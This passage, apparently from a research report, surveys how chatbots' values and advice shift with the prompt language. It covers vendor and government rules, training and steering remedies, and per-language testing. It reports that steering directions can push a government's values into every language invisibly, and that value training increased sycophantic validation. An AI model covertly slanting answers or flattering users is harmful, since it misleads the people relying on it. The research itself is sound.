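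OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) gives more specific rules. It says that localisation, meaning adapting a product to a country, may affect language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". The policy accompanies a programme to adapt OpenAI's models for particular countries, including a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum.

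This rule works well for the question about autocracy but poorly for the one about caring for a parent, because a chatbot can mention the parents first in one language and the salary first in another without changing any facts. The same policy also says that AI should reflect "cultural norms and values", which might seem to permit this difference in emphasis. The 2025 *Model Spec* forbade selective emphasis, but only when the model uses it to pursue an agenda of its own. It isn't clear that a slant picked up from training data counts as an agenda.

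The commitment on localisation also applies only to OpenAI's own consumer products. Companies that build on its models have more freedom. In one example from the 2025 document, a company instructs the model to oppose affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction.

OpenAI updated the *Model Spec* in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), objectivity remains a strong default. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one merely because it thinks they would like to hear it. By that standard, a model shouldn't assume that someone wants family-first advice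 because they write in Hindi. However, the new version also tells the model to follow relevant social norms, and a model could use the language to decide which norms are relevant. OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes.

OpenAI leaves so much to users and developers because it doesn't want to be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", as it says in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. It can avoid much of that by having its models follow instructions. But when a user gives none, the default answer still prioritizes some considerations over others, and OpenAI is responsible for that default.

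### When the law requires particular values

Governments can make some of these choices for developers. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". They also ban content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 directed federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". It named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma to avoid. The order did not impose these standards on chatbots offered to the public.

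A company may be unable to satisfy both Chinese law and its own rule on objectivity with the same answer to some questions, for example whether China's government is autocratic. It could offer a separate version in China or stay out of that market. It could also give users everywhere the answer that complies with Chinese law, but that would extend the Chinese government's requirements to people it doesn't govern.

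Prompt language is the wrong basis for applying such a law. The Chinese rules depend on where a company offers its service, so they cover an English prompt in Shanghai but not a Chinese prompt in Toronto. Keeping the versions separate may also require care in training. When researchers trained Llama on Chinese state media, its answers in other languages also became more favourable to the government.

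OpenAI's 2025 rules limited localisation but made an exception for legal compliance. That exception appears to remain in force, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the 2025 rules with the updated version and found the section containing it unchanged. OpenAI promises that ChatGPT will tell users, in each affected answer, what type of information it has removed for legal reasons and why. OpenAI also promises to identify any information it adds.

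Such notices work best when the law requires a deletion. A duty to uphold certain values could instead change which facts come first or which word describes a government, and those changes are hard to explain in a notice. A government could also forbid the notice. The company would then have to break its promise to users or stop offering the service there, which might leave users in that country with only chatbots from companies that never made the promise.

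## Can training or instructions make a model's values steadier across languages?

Preference training can make a model's answers agree more often across languages, but much of the gain disappears on questions unlike the ones in the training set. Steering and instructions can change which values a model expresses, but they are less reliable at making its answers agree across languages. Translating every question into English would make the answers match, but all users would then get the values the model expresses in English.

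All the evidence here comes from model outputs. Researchers compared the answers with each other or with surveys, or used other models to score them, but none measured whether users were better off. Steadier answers are an improvement only where consistency is the right goal.

### Changing the training data

The most fundamental remedy is to change a model's training text, either by adding more text in underrepresented languages or by removing slanted text.

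Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, studied how the mix of languages relates to the way a model represents values internally. Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. The researchers gave models pairs of opposite texts, such as a request for help making breakfast and one for help making a bomb, and averaged the differences between their activations. This average is a direction that represents one concept, in this case harmfulness. They did this for seven concepts, including fairness and truthfulness, in 16 languages.

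Llama 2 was trained mostly on English text, and its internal directions for values in English differed from those in other languages. Xu and colleagues advise developers not to let one language dominate the training text and to add text in the scarcest languages.

This is weak evidence that rebalancing the languages in the training data would help. The three model families in the study differ in much besides their mix of languages, and nobody retrained a model on a more even mix to see whether its answers converged. A model can also use the same internal direction for fairness in two languages and still give the woman with the job offer different advice in each. More text could even widen the differences, since extra Hindi text might teach the model more of what Hindi writers think about family.

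Removing slanted text from training data has not been tested as a remedy, even for state media, which is fairly easy to recognise. For advice about work and family, there is no obvious set of documents to remove. Anthropic hopes to trace the differences in Claude's values to particular data or training stages, which would show where to intervene.

### Training towards the answer most languages give

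Developers can use preference training without finding out why a model's values change with the language. Resck and colleagues designed a version called consensus-driven preference optimisation for questions that have no single correct answer. They want a user with a fixed *persona*, a description of the user given to the model, to get the same answer in every language.

They used multiple-choice questions about everyday life in English, Spanish, Chinese, Arabic, Indonesian, Korean, Greek and Persian. The method has five steps:

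1. Ask the model each question in all eight languages, without mentioning a country.
2. Find the option that the most languages chose. It becomes the consensus if at least two languages chose it and no other option ties with it.
3. Make a training pair for each language, with the consensus as the better answer. If the model disagreed in that language, its own answer is the worse one. Otherwise, the worse answer is another option picked at random.
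4. Drop some of the questions on which languages disagreed, so that the languages that disagree most often don't dominate the training.
5. Train the model on the pairs, keeping all eight versions of a question together so that each update pulls the languages towards the same answer.

The "consensus" can be an answer the model chose in fewer than half of the languages. If it chooses option A in three languages, B in two, C in two and D in one, the training favours A in all eight. Requiring a strict majority did not produce more agreement.

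The last step uses a standard objective called direct preference optimisation. For each pair, the training program tries to reduce

loss = −log σ(β × [log(*p*₊/*q*₊) − log(*p*₋/*q*₋)]).

Here *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the probabilities that the model now gives to the better and the worse answer, and *q*₊ and *q*₋ are the probabilities it gave them before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely training keeps the model to its starting point. Suppose the model first gives the consensus answer a probability of 0.2 and its own answer 0.5, and training changes these to 0.4 and 0.3. With β set to 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.26. The loss does not depend on whether the consensus answer is true or suits anyone.

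### Agreement is different from fitting the user

To measure consistency, Resck and colleagues adapted Fleiss's kappa, a statistic for agreement between several raters, and treated each language as a rater:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the share of language pairs that give the same answer, averaged over the questions. Chance agreement is the probability that two answers drawn at random from the whole set would match. The researchers changed the measure to count each unusable answer as its own category. An unusable answer therefore never matches another answer, and a model can't raise its score by failing in several languages at once.

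An invented example shows what the measure leaves out. A user tells the model he is from Mexico, then asks in Spanish, English and Korean what people like him usually have for breakfast and which sport they follow. The Mexican answers are chilaquiles and football, and the American ones are cereal and baseball.

| Model | Spanish | English | Korean | κ | Answers that fit the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
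| A | American | American | American | 1.00 | 0 of 6 |
| B | Mexican | American | American | 0.08 | 2 of 6 |
| C | Mexican | Mexican | Mexican | 1.00 | 6 of 6 |

Model B's answers match in one of the three language pairs on each question, so observed agreement is 0.33. Cereal and baseball each make up two of the six answers, and chilaquiles and football one each, so chance agreement is (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/36 = 0.28. Kappa is therefore 0.08, barely better than chance. Model A has a perfect score even though its answers never take the user into account, while model B at least gets his Spanish questions right.

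Resck and colleagues therefore measured both. The table shows κ before and after training, first without a persona and then averaged over eight personas, such as a person from Mexico. The last column shows how often the answers matched the persona's country.

| Model | κ, no persona | κ, with persona | Answers that fit the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.31 → 0.41 | 0.32 → 0.41 | 42% → 43% |
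| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 → 0.48 | 0.42 → 0.47 | 50% → 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.58 → 0.66 | 0.62 → 0.66 | 58% → 56% |

Agreement rose in all three models. Resck and colleagues set out to improve it when the model is given a persona, but there the gains for Llama and Gemma were only about 0.05, with a sampling error of around 0.03 on each score. The gains were larger without a persona, where the researchers accept that adapting to the language is often appropriate. They recommend using the method only when a persona defines the expected culture, yet the training questions contain no personas.

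Llama moved somewhat closer to model A, becoming more consistent but fitting its users less well. Its accuracy on questions about the countries in the training data fell from 70% to 62%. A variant that softens the consensus recovered most of the lost fit and accuracy. Even after training, none of the models matched the persona's country in as many as 60% of its answers.

The consensus answers also leaned towards the United States, whose share of them was up to 4.1 percentage points higher than its share of the original model's answers. This could have made the models more American, but no country's share of their answers changed by more than 1.2 points after training.

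The improvement also appeared when the same kinds of question were asked without answer options. All the questions were about customs and daily life, so it is still unclear whether the training would make a model's advice about ageing parents more consistent across languages. No one asked Mexican users whether the new answers suited them better.

### Questions unlike the training questions

*A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for doubt. The study compared several methods on three small open models, training them on questions that have one correct answer everywhere.

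One method treats the model's English answer as the better one and translates it into the other language. This worked well when the answers were words or names, but it lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy by about 13 points on multiple-choice questions about common sense. Another method takes a vote among the model's answers in different languages, much as in consensus training. Its gains were small, probably because the winning answer was correct only 39% to 60% of the time.

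The most reliable method was direct consistency optimisation, from *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026). It trains the model to rank the possible answers in the same order in every language, without anyone deciding in advance which answer is right. When Qi and colleagues trained on all the languages together, the method raised consistency by 7 to 20 points out of 100 on the kind of question used in training, and accuracy also rose.

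Much less of this improvement carried over to other questions. Models trained on fill-in-the-blank facts hardly became more consistent on exam questions. Models trained on common-sense questions improved by 4 to 7 points on the exam, probably because both tests use lettered answers such as A or B. Developers who train a model to answer consistently about capital cities therefore have little reason to expect steadier advice about the job offer.

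Qi and colleagues also checked whether consistency training erases differences that should remain. On multiple-choice questions about local customs, the preference-trained models showed no general loss of accuracy. When the models wrote their own answers, accuracy in languages other than English sometimes fell, by up to 4.3 points.

That fall in accuracy may not be entirely bad, because the test assumes that a user's language shows where they live. In the researchers' example, a model asked whether to tip in a restaurant should say yes in English and no in Japanese. But a Japanese speaker eating out in Chicago needs to be told yes, which the test would mark wrong. Some of the fall could come from models relying less on language to guess the user's country, which would help migrants.

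### Side effects of training in a value

A developer might try to train in the missing value, for example by training Claude to answer more rigorously in Hindi. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, show that this can change more than the chosen value. They took four public preference datasets and used a model to label the values in each answer. For each of 15 values, such as honesty or creativity, they kept the pairs in which only one answer expressed the value, marked that answer as better, and trained eight open models on those pairs. After training, they also instructed the models to express the value.

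Pushing models towards one value also strengthened related values. Models pushed towards creativity also stressed innovation, and those pushed towards justice stressed fairness. More surprisingly, pushing models towards any of the 15 values made them more empathetic and more inclined to validate what the user said. Models refused harmful requests more often when pushed towards honesty or empathy, and less often when pushed towards creativity, which reduced refusals even more than violence or deception did. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and maths hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would miss these effects.

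For users, the extra validation is the most worrying result. The bakery owner needs someone to question the 300 loaves, but a model trained to be more honest in Hindi might also become more likely to tell her that her plan is exciting. Arora and colleagues cite earlier work that found training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and less accurate.

Training may not be solely to blame for the results on validation and refusals, because they come from models that had both the training and the instruction. In models that had already been through ordinary preference training, the extra training alone raised the share of answers that expressed the chosen value only from about 3% to about 4%, while the instruction alone raised it to between 16% and 54%. The labels were also unreliable for some values. Human checkers agreed with only 38% of the empathy labels. The study did not compare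 languages or involve users, so the effect on the bakery owner is a guess.

### Steering towards Chinese social values

*Steering* changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves the trained model itself unchanged. *Same Values, Different Languages?* tested this in September 2026 with twelve "Chinese Social Values", including harmony, freedom, the rule of law and patriotism. The list matches the "core socialist values" in China's rules for chatbots.

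The researchers took topics from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, and had a DeepSeek model turn them into dilemmas. Each dilemma has one option that upholds a value and another that puts something else first, such as personal gain. Trained students checked the dilemmas, and the team translated the 14,400 that remained from Chinese into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish.

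To find the direction for a value, the researchers averaged a layer's activations for the options that uphold it, then subtracted the average for the options that conflict with it. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the averages are (4, 3) and (1, −1), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8).

When the model later answers a question, the program adds a multiple of that direction to its activations. If the multiple is 2, activations of (1, 1) become (2.2, 2.6). The program does this only in the layers where the two averages were furthest apart, and only when the activations already point roughly in the value's direction. The second condition is meant to keep answers to unrelated questions from changing.

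The models then rated how closely each value-upholding action matched what they would choose. The table shows the average rating out of 100, before and after steering, in the four languages with full results. The last column is the gap between the highest and lowest language averages, calculated before rounding.

| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 64 → 83 | 88 → 92 | 80 → 90 | 91 → 93 | 28 → 10 |
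| Llama 3.1 8B | 88 → 92 | 89 → 93 | 87 → 93 | 82 → 100 | 7 → 8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 89 → 95 | 94 → 97 | 90 → 96 | 90 → 96 | 5 → 2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 89 → 91 | 89 → 91 | 92 → 92 | 87 → 88 | 4 → 4 |

Steering raised every rating, but it clearly narrowed the gap between languages only in Mistral and Qwen3. Llama's Russian answers went from the least supportive to the most supportive. The ratings started so high that they had little room to rise, and they may make the models look better than they are. When Qwen3 had to choose between the two actions, it chose the one that upheld the value only about 62% of the time before steering. Steering raised that share by 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the language.

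Steering only the selected layers had small side effects on Qwen3, whose score fell by 0.5 points on humanities questions and 0.3 on science questions. Steering every layer lowered the model's support for the values and made its wording much more repetitive. The researchers also report better scores on an existing safety test with free-form answers, though they picked the 371 questions themselves. All these scores came from models or fixed formulas, so they don't show how readers would react to a steered answer.

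A direction that the researchers found in Chinese also raised support in the other five languages. This is useful to a developer who wants steadier values, and also to a government that wants its own values in every language. A user in Cairo would see no instruction or other sign that anyone had adjusted the answer. Any government or company that controlled the computers running the model could build such a direction from its own texts. One advantage of steering over training is that a company could switch it on for the service it offers in China and leave the same model unchanged elsewhere.

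Other attempts to improve consistency through steering have been less successful. When Resck and colleagues steered their models towards a persona, agreement between languages hardly changed. Qi and colleagues tested a method that shifts the activations for other languages towards the English ones. In one case, the method raised Aya Expanse's consistency by 26.5 points but lowered its accuracy by 27.2 points. The model had begun to give nearly the same letter to every question, so its answers were consistent but not useful.

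A direction's effects also depend on the examples used to find it. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared directions from answers in which a model expressed a value unprompted with directions from answers in which it had been told to. The two overlap, and both carried over from English to other languages, including Korean and French. But the part found only in the instructed answers made models follow instructions more closely in general, and even affected attempts to talk them out of their safety rules. The part found only in the unprompted answers made the models' wording more varied.

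### Telling the model which culture to answer for

*Cultural prompting* means telling a model to answer as, or for, a person from a given culture. Anyone who can write a prompt can use it, since it needs no access to the model's internals. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) found that five popular models, asked in English, gave answers closest to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the models which country to answer for brought many answers closer to that country's survey results.

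In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on five open models, using the sentence "You are a citizen of" followed by the country's name. They turned the answers to ten survey questions into a position on a map of countries' values and measured its distance from the country's real position. The sentence still had an effect. A program that searched for better wording usually brought the answers closer than the handwritten sentence did. But the program searched for prompts that reduce this distance, and a good position on a map built from ten questions is weak evidence of the advice a user would get.

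How far a model moves depends a lot on the model. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, gave six models a survey that yields scores on six cultural dimensions, then added up how far the scores were from those of the United States and China. They count a total of 90 or less as a strong match. Averaged over the six models, the distance from China was:

- 225 in English with no country named
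- 191 in Chinese with no country named
- 177 in Chinese with an instruction to answer as someone from China
- 158 in English with that instruction.

The instruction helped most in English, where it cut the distance by 30%. But even the smallest distance from China was larger than the models' distance from the United States in English without the instruction, which was 109. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could come fairly close to either country. GPT-5 and both DeepSeek models stayed closer to the United States whatever the researchers tried, so a model from a Chinese developer won't necessarily reflect Chinese values.

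Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, found a similar limit when they tested ten models on 63 survey questions in 11 languages. Naming the culture in the prompt brought answers closer to the country's real survey results than changing the language did, and doing both was no better than naming the culture in English. All ten models still leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

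Some of the changes were stereotypes. Asked to describe an ideal job as a Dutch person, Gemini described leading bicycle tours past windmills and tulip fields. Llama, answering as a Russian, began several replies with "Comrade". If a chatbot treats the woman with the job offer as "a person from India" in this way, its reply may reflect a caricature of a dutiful daughter.

The wording of the instruction also matters. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compared three instructions across four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6: telling the model which country the user lives in, telling it to play a person from that country, and asking it how people there would answer. Naming a country often changed the answers a great deal, but did not always bring them closer to the answers people there give.

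These studies mostly test whether a model can imitate a country, which is a different goal from giving one user steady answers. Resck and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on steadiness. Before any extra training, naming the persona's country raised κ by only 0.02 to 0.04, and the language of the question kept much of its influence.

Cultural prompting is more useful for local knowledge. Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, found that models often give English-centred answers in other languages even when they can produce the local answer, and that stating the cultural context helps them give it. This could help the person in Egypt who wanted a realistic price for a wedding. Nobody has tested whether people make better decisions with culturally prompted advice, and checking whether answers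 match a national average is a poor substitute.

### Translating every question into English

A developer could also translate each question into English, have the model answer in English, and translate the answer back. No study in this report tested this on questions about values, but it might improve some answers, since writing advice in English first improved some answers in Hindi.

The language effect would also seem to vanish. Suppose a model puts career first in 80% of its English answers about the job offer and in 50% of its Hindi ones. After the change, both figures would be about 80%, so an audit comparing the two languages would find that the gap had closed, even though the model and its training data were the same as before.

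Any slant in the English answers, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro's praise for China's political system, would then reach users in every language, and they couldn't notice it by comparing answers across languages.

The values in the model's English answers would spread to its other languages. In most models researchers have tested, these values are closest to those of the United States and other Western countries. The woman with the job offer might get advice that gives her own career more weight than she would give it. The bakery owner who writes to Claude in Hindi might benefit, because Claude's English answers are more rigorous.

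Translation may do less harm to the diversity of moral views than it seems. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, compared one model's moral judgements in several languages with surveys of real populations. The judgements varied with the language but did not preserve the moral differences between countries.

Translating a question is more certain to lose practical information. The translated question no longer contains the formal pronoun or regional word that hinted at who was asking. Without those clues, the model may assume the user is American, as it often does when asked about public rules in English. A woman in Bogotá who asks in Spanish about unemployment insurance could then get an answer, in good Spanish, about a benefit that exists only in the United States. The developer could tell the model the question's original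 language, but the model could then use it to guess her values as well as her country.

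## What can developers do in the product itself?

Developers can reduce some of these harms without changing the model. They can test each language separately and have the chatbot ask where a user lives, show a second view, or warn about a known difference. For practical questions, asking where the user lives is the most promising of these measures, but being asked questions can make people less careful. In one experiment, people who had answered a chatbot's questions accepted 52% of its faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% for people who got an answer straight away.

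The user studies in this section were in English, and the comparisons between languages come from model outputs. Nobody has tested whether any of these measures protects people from the effects of a chatbot's values changing with the language.

### Asking before assuming

A chatbot that guesses the user's country from the language can give the student in Toronto the wrong rules on unemployment insurance. The simplest remedy is for the chatbot to ask "Which country's rules do you need?" whenever the answer depends on the country.

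Developers can't tell which country a user is in from language alone. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) point out that French is an official language of 29 countries. They asked 32 models 44 questions, such as what the emergency phone number is, in 12 languages without naming a country. In languages other than English, half of the responses included the American answer, although only about 26% of the correct local answers match it. One response in Spanish gave 911, which works in Mexico, but Spain uses 112.

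When Mor-Lan and colleagues named the country in the prompt, models still made some errors. Among models that were right more than 70% of the time, the more accurate ones gave the American answer in a larger share of their errors. A product that asks for the country should also check that the answer applies there.

When a user faces a personal choice, the chatbot should ask about their circumstances. It could ask the woman with the job offer how much help her parents need and what worries her most about leaving.

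Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured a less obvious drawback of asking users questions in *Is That Clear?*, a study of 180 people. Each person worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and having it installed within a week. Half got an answer from the chatbot immediately, while the other half first answered two questions about their preferences, such as whether they would install the lock themselves. In both groups, two of the chatbot's three answers broke a stated requirement, for example by recommending a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

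People who had answered the chatbot's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, and only 17% agreed that answering took extra effort. But they spent less time reading each of its answers (55 seconds, compared with 81 in the other group) and accepted more of them unchanged, both correct and faulty. They were more likely to accept a faulty answer if the error concerned something the chatbot had asked about (60%) than if it concerned something else (43%). In the first case, the faulty part still followed the preference they had just stated, which may have made it look settled.

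Asking could still be worthwhile because it should prevent some errors in real use. Suppose 30% of answers apply the wrong country's rules when the chatbot guesses, and 10% do when it asks. At the acceptance rates in the experiment, the share of users who accept a wrong answer would fall from about 12% (0.30 × 0.39) to about 5% (0.10 × 0.52). Asking would increase that share only if it prevented less than a quarter of the errors.

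Zheng and colleagues suggest showing users which requirements the system has checked and which conclusions rest on assumptions, and having the system run extra checks on the parts it asked about. They did not test either idea, and they warn that simply marking a topic as "covered" could make people check it even less.

Frequent questions would also become tiresome. Wang and Suresh note that such questions could especially burden newcomers, who may not know the official terms. If the chatbot answers before it knows the country, they recommend that it first state which country the answer covers. It could also briefly compare several countries, though a comparison takes longer to read.

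A product could ask users about their circumstances once and save the answers, but then the company would hold a record of their country, family duties or immigration problems. It would learn less by asking which country's rules someone needs than by asking where they come from. Users should also be able to skip the question or delete their answer, especially if they share an account with the relatives they are asking about.

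A region setting is another way to avoid repeated questions. Van Liemt and colleagues propose configuration files for each region that would change how readily a model refuses sensitive requests. Such a setting could supply the right emergency number, but using it to choose values would apply a national average to people who disagree with it.

Developers should also check the instructions they already give the model. When Wang and Suresh told models to give only one answer, the share of responses that relied on a single country's rules rose from 37% to 76% for American companies' models and from 44% to 72% for Chinese companies' models. An instruction to answer "directly and concisely" had no such effect, so a company that wants short answers can ask for brevity instead of a single answer.

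### Showing more than one view

A user who reads only one answer can't see what another answer would have emphasized. The product could show the woman two short answers, one that starts with her career and one that starts with her parents. It could also add a note on how the answer tends to differ in another language.

The closest user test of a tool for comparing languages involved Wikipedia rather than a chatbot. *WikiGap* (2025) describes a browser extension that marks places in an English Wikipedia article where the French, Russian or Chinese edition has extra facts. Clicking a mark opens a panel that shows the fact in English and links to the original sentence. Twenty-one people took two open-book quizzes about dishes such as paella, one with the extension and one with Wikipedia's ordinary links between languages.

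| | With the extension | With ordinary links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 91% | 73% |
| Average time | 12.4 minutes | 20.8 minutes |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 82.5 | 48.2 |

The results probably overstate the benefit, because the researchers wrote the quiz questions from facts the extension displayed. Eight participants were also students on the course where the project began. The interviews are more relevant to chatbots. Some participants had assumed that the English article contained everything in the other editions, and they became more interested in other languages once they saw that it didn't. Chatbot users may similarly assume they would get the same advice in any language.

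But Wikipedia's editions have human authors, so a fact labelled "French" does come from people writing in French, whereas a chatbot's answer in Hindi doesn't necessarily represent Hindi speakers. On the Swiss ballots, for example, the differences between the models' answers in each language did not match the differences between voters. Users who see an answer labelled "the Hindi view" could therefore learn a false stereotype. A label that describes the answer, such as "puts your parents' care first", would be safer.

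Chatbots that present both sides of an issue may also be less likely to push users toward one view. In Song and colleagues' experiment on preparing for a discussion, people talked with one of three chatbots about whether economic growth helps the environment. One always disagreed with them, one always agreed, and one gave an argument for each side. Afterward, 59% of people whose chatbot disagreed with them had changed their stated position, compared with 31% of those who heard both sides. People also trusted the balanced chatbot more, rating it 5.5 on a seven-point scale, against 4.6 for the opposing one.

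The 31% doesn't measure the influence of balanced answers, because 33% of people whose chatbot only agreed with them also changed position. Some people may have changed position only because they were unsure how to answer, and the experiment had no comparison group without a chatbot. It also covered only one topic and used an old model (GPT-3.5) and a student sample. The results support showing both sides to avoid pushing people in one direction, but they don't show that this helps people make better decisions.

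A request for several views can also bring back the original bias. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions led them to list more answers, and the more a model's lists grew, the more its American answers tended to increase (a correlation of 0.95). Asked in Korean for an international phone code, one model gave the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. Across all models, 17.5% of responses combined a correct local answer with an unnecessary American one. If developers just ask the model for "another perspective", users in every language may get the same American one. It would be better to ask for the strongest case for the option the first answer favoured less.

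Showing two views is a poor way to answer a settled or urgent question. If the patient with the headache sees one answer recommending the emergency room and another recommending waiting, they may choose the cheaper one. Extra views also take time to read, which is why *WikiGap* limits each language to ten facts and lets readers choose which languages to see. It isn't clear how many people would want several views from a chatbot, since van Liemt and colleagues asked whether an unsure system should offer several versions but did not report how many said yes.

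### What a useful notice would say

A general warning such as "AI answers may be biased" gives readers little protection because it doesn't specify which way an answer leans or what to check. It also appears on every answer, so it can't help readers distinguish a slanted answer from a sound one. Even a specific warning about the biased writing tool did not reduce the tool's influence.

A specific notice would have to name the assumption or emphasis, say how it affects the answer, and give the user something to do about it. Two invented examples show the difference:

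- **Unemployment insurance:** "This answer uses the rules in China. If you worked in another country, tell me which one, because the benefit and the deadline may be different."
- **The job offer:** "In our tests, answers in English put career first more often than answers in Hindi. This reply says little about who would care for your parents. Would you like to go through that?"

The first notice needs only the answer itself, but the second needs test results for that language and type of question, and the developer would have to update it whenever the model changed. If the tests found a dangerous difference, such as less urgent medical advice in one language, the developer should correct the advice, because a notice would leave the patient to work out which answer was right.

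A useful notice has to mention what a reply leaves out, because notices that point only to biased wording would miss much of a language effect. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) describes a gauge for news text that rates a statement as low bias if no more than 10% of its words are biased, and as high bias if more than 30% are. A reply about the job offer could ignore the parents entirely without using a biased word, and the gauge would rate it as low bias.

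A specific notice can also lead users to discount correct information. Telling people that ChatGPT was biased against their party made them harder to persuade, even though ChatGPT was correcting a misconception. If the bakery owner read in a notice that feedback in Russian tends to be harsh, she might dismiss the question about the 300 loaves. The notice should direct her to something she can check, such as the sales figure, without suggesting that she discount the whole answer.

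### A test for each language

Developers can't write such notices, or know which differences to fix, until they measure each language. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. **Pair the questions.** Choose questions that users actually ask and write a version in each language. If one version names a country, every version should name the same country.
2. **Have native speakers check the translations.** They should look for changes in meaning, tone and implied location. Mor-Lan and colleagues told their translators to use the general Hebrew word for "parliament" and avoid "Knesset", which would have revealed that the question was about Israel. A second person checked every translation.
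3. **Set tolerances.** Decide how large a difference is acceptable for each type of question before seeing any results, to avoid the temptation to set the limit just above the gap that turns up.
4. **Repeat the runs.** Ask every question several times in each language, with the instructions the product really uses. Include a second wording in each language.
5. **Score the answers and compare the gaps.** Have more than one person score a sample. In Wang and Suresh's study, a second bilingual scorer agreed with the first on 83% of 150 answers.
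6. **Test again after every update.** Changes to the product's instructions count as updates too, since they can alter the answers as much as a new model can.

Repeating the runs matters because a model's answers vary even when the question stays the same. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test of whether models treat countries equally in political conflicts, corrects for this with control pairs. A judge model scores the inconsistency between two answers from 0 to 15, and the researchers subtract the average score for control pairs from the average for the pairs they are studying. Without this subtraction, a model would seem biased simply because two long answers are never identical.

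The tolerance for differences between languages should depend on how a difference could affect the user. These limits are invented examples of how a developer might set it.

| Question | What to compare between languages | Largest acceptable gap |
|---|---|---|
| How does ibuprofen work? | Answers that contain an error | 1 point |
| Does this headache need emergency care? (country stated) | Answers that recommend the emergency room | 2 points |
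| Is this business plan ready? | Answers that name the most serious flaw | 5 points |
| Should I take the job? | Answers that put family first | 10 points |

### Is a six-point gap real?

Suppose a developer asks a chatbot the same 50 questions about work and family in English and in Hindi. The chatbot puts family first in 40% of its English answers and 46% of its Hindi answers, a gap of 6 points. The developer then repeats the English run and gets 44%, 4 points higher than the first time.

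One repeat is too few to subtract its difference and attribute the remaining 2 points to language. The next repeat could differ by 1 point or by 8, so the developer needs enough repeats to find out how far apart two runs usually are.

Suppose two runs in the same language differ by 4 points on average, in Hindi as well as in English. If the results follow a bell curve, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 5 points. Even if language had no effect, a gap of 6 points or more would appear about 23% of the time, so a single run in each language isn't enough to show that a gap of this size is real.

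Averaging ten runs in each language would reduce the standard deviation of the gap to

5 / √10 ≈ 1.6 points.

If the averages were still 40% and 46%, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 3 to 9 points. The gap would then almost certainly be real, and what to do about it would depend on the type of question. For the job offer, the whole interval would be below the limit of 10 points, so the developer could accept the gap. For the headache, the whole interval would be above the limit of 2, so the developer should fix it. For the business plan, the interval would include the limit of 5, so the developer would need more runs.

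Asking the same questions more times can't correct for the effect of their wording. If rewording the English questions moves the average by 5 points, a 6-point gap between English and Hindi may have little to do with language. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which gave models a political questionnaire in 14 languages, therefore estimates separately how much of the variation comes from language, phrasing and the format of the answer options.

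The choice of questions adds uncertainty too. A common way to measure it is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random set of questions from the original list and recalculates the result. In each draw, some questions may appear more than once and others not at all. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) uses bootstrap intervals to show how stable a model's average political stance is in each language. Wang and Suresh resampled both questions and models. The language gap in how often American companies' models assumed Chinese rules was 42.5 percentage points, with an interval from 17 to 65. Treating all the answers as independent would have given a margin of only about 6 points either way.

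Developers should also count how often each answer changes between languages and between repeat runs, because an average can hide switches in opposite directions, as it did for DeepSeek on the Swiss ballots.

A company that compares 19 languages with English should expect about one false alarm at the usual 5% threshold, even if language has no effect. It can check any suspicious result with a fresh set of runs before changing the product. For the factual and medical questions, it also needs correct answers from a source other than the model.

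### Monitoring after release

A fixed set of questions will miss some of what people ask. Anthropic suggests measuring the values Claude expresses before and after a model's release to catch unexpected shifts. It also proposes looking for links between these values and known problems, such as behaviour that departs from Claude's constitution.

The main difficulty is that users change as well as models. If many students start using a chatbot in Indonesian during exam season, its answers may become briefer because the requests have changed. A developer can reduce this problem by giving the updated model to a random half of users in each language for a short time. The two halves are likely to ask similar questions, so a difference in the answers they get would probably come from the update. The fixed questions would still be useful for checking whether the model's answers to the same prompts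 have changed.

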